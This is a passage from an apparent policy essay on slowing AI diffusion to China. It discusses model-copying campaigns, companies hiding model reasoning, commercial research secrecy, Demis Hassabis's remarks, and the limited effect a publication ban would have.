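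The United States could keep more of its lead during a slowdown if it also reduced copying of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic has early evidence that such measures reduce the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and most of the actions it takes, and can train another model on them. In September, Alibaba's copying campaign involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks.

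Copying would matter less the longer a restriction lasted, because Chinese companies would eventually exhaust what they could learn from existing American models. They would then depend on their own research or on stolen secrets. ChinaTalk doubts that scarce chips make Chinese companies better at finding efficient methods, because American companies can run more experiments. That is a reason to expect slower Chinese progress at first, but China might not stay behind for decades.

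### What commercial secrecy shows

AI companies already restrict the spread of research for their own reasons. Google published the transformer in 2017, but by 2023 OpenAI was withholding even the size and architecture of GPT-4. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that commercial pressure prevents companies from sharing some research as openly as before. He listed this among the constraints on AI's growth, along with shortages of memory chips, and said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

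Employees at the leading laboratories generally told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because researchers change companies so quickly that their employers might as well publish. Both views could be partly right. A new employee can bring the main idea of a method without remembering every detail, and outsiders such as university researchers may learn nothing. Hassabis didn't estimate how large the effect of secrecy is.

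Capabilities improved faster after 2024 even though the leading companies were publishing less. Secrecy clearly didn't stop progress, though it may have slowed it while growing investment and computing power made up the difference. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later and published its method. Knowing that an approach works can save a competitor many failed experiments, even if the inventor reveals nothing else.

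A law that banned only publication would change little at the leading companies, because they already keep their most valuable methods secret. It would mostly affect universities and developers that publish their work.
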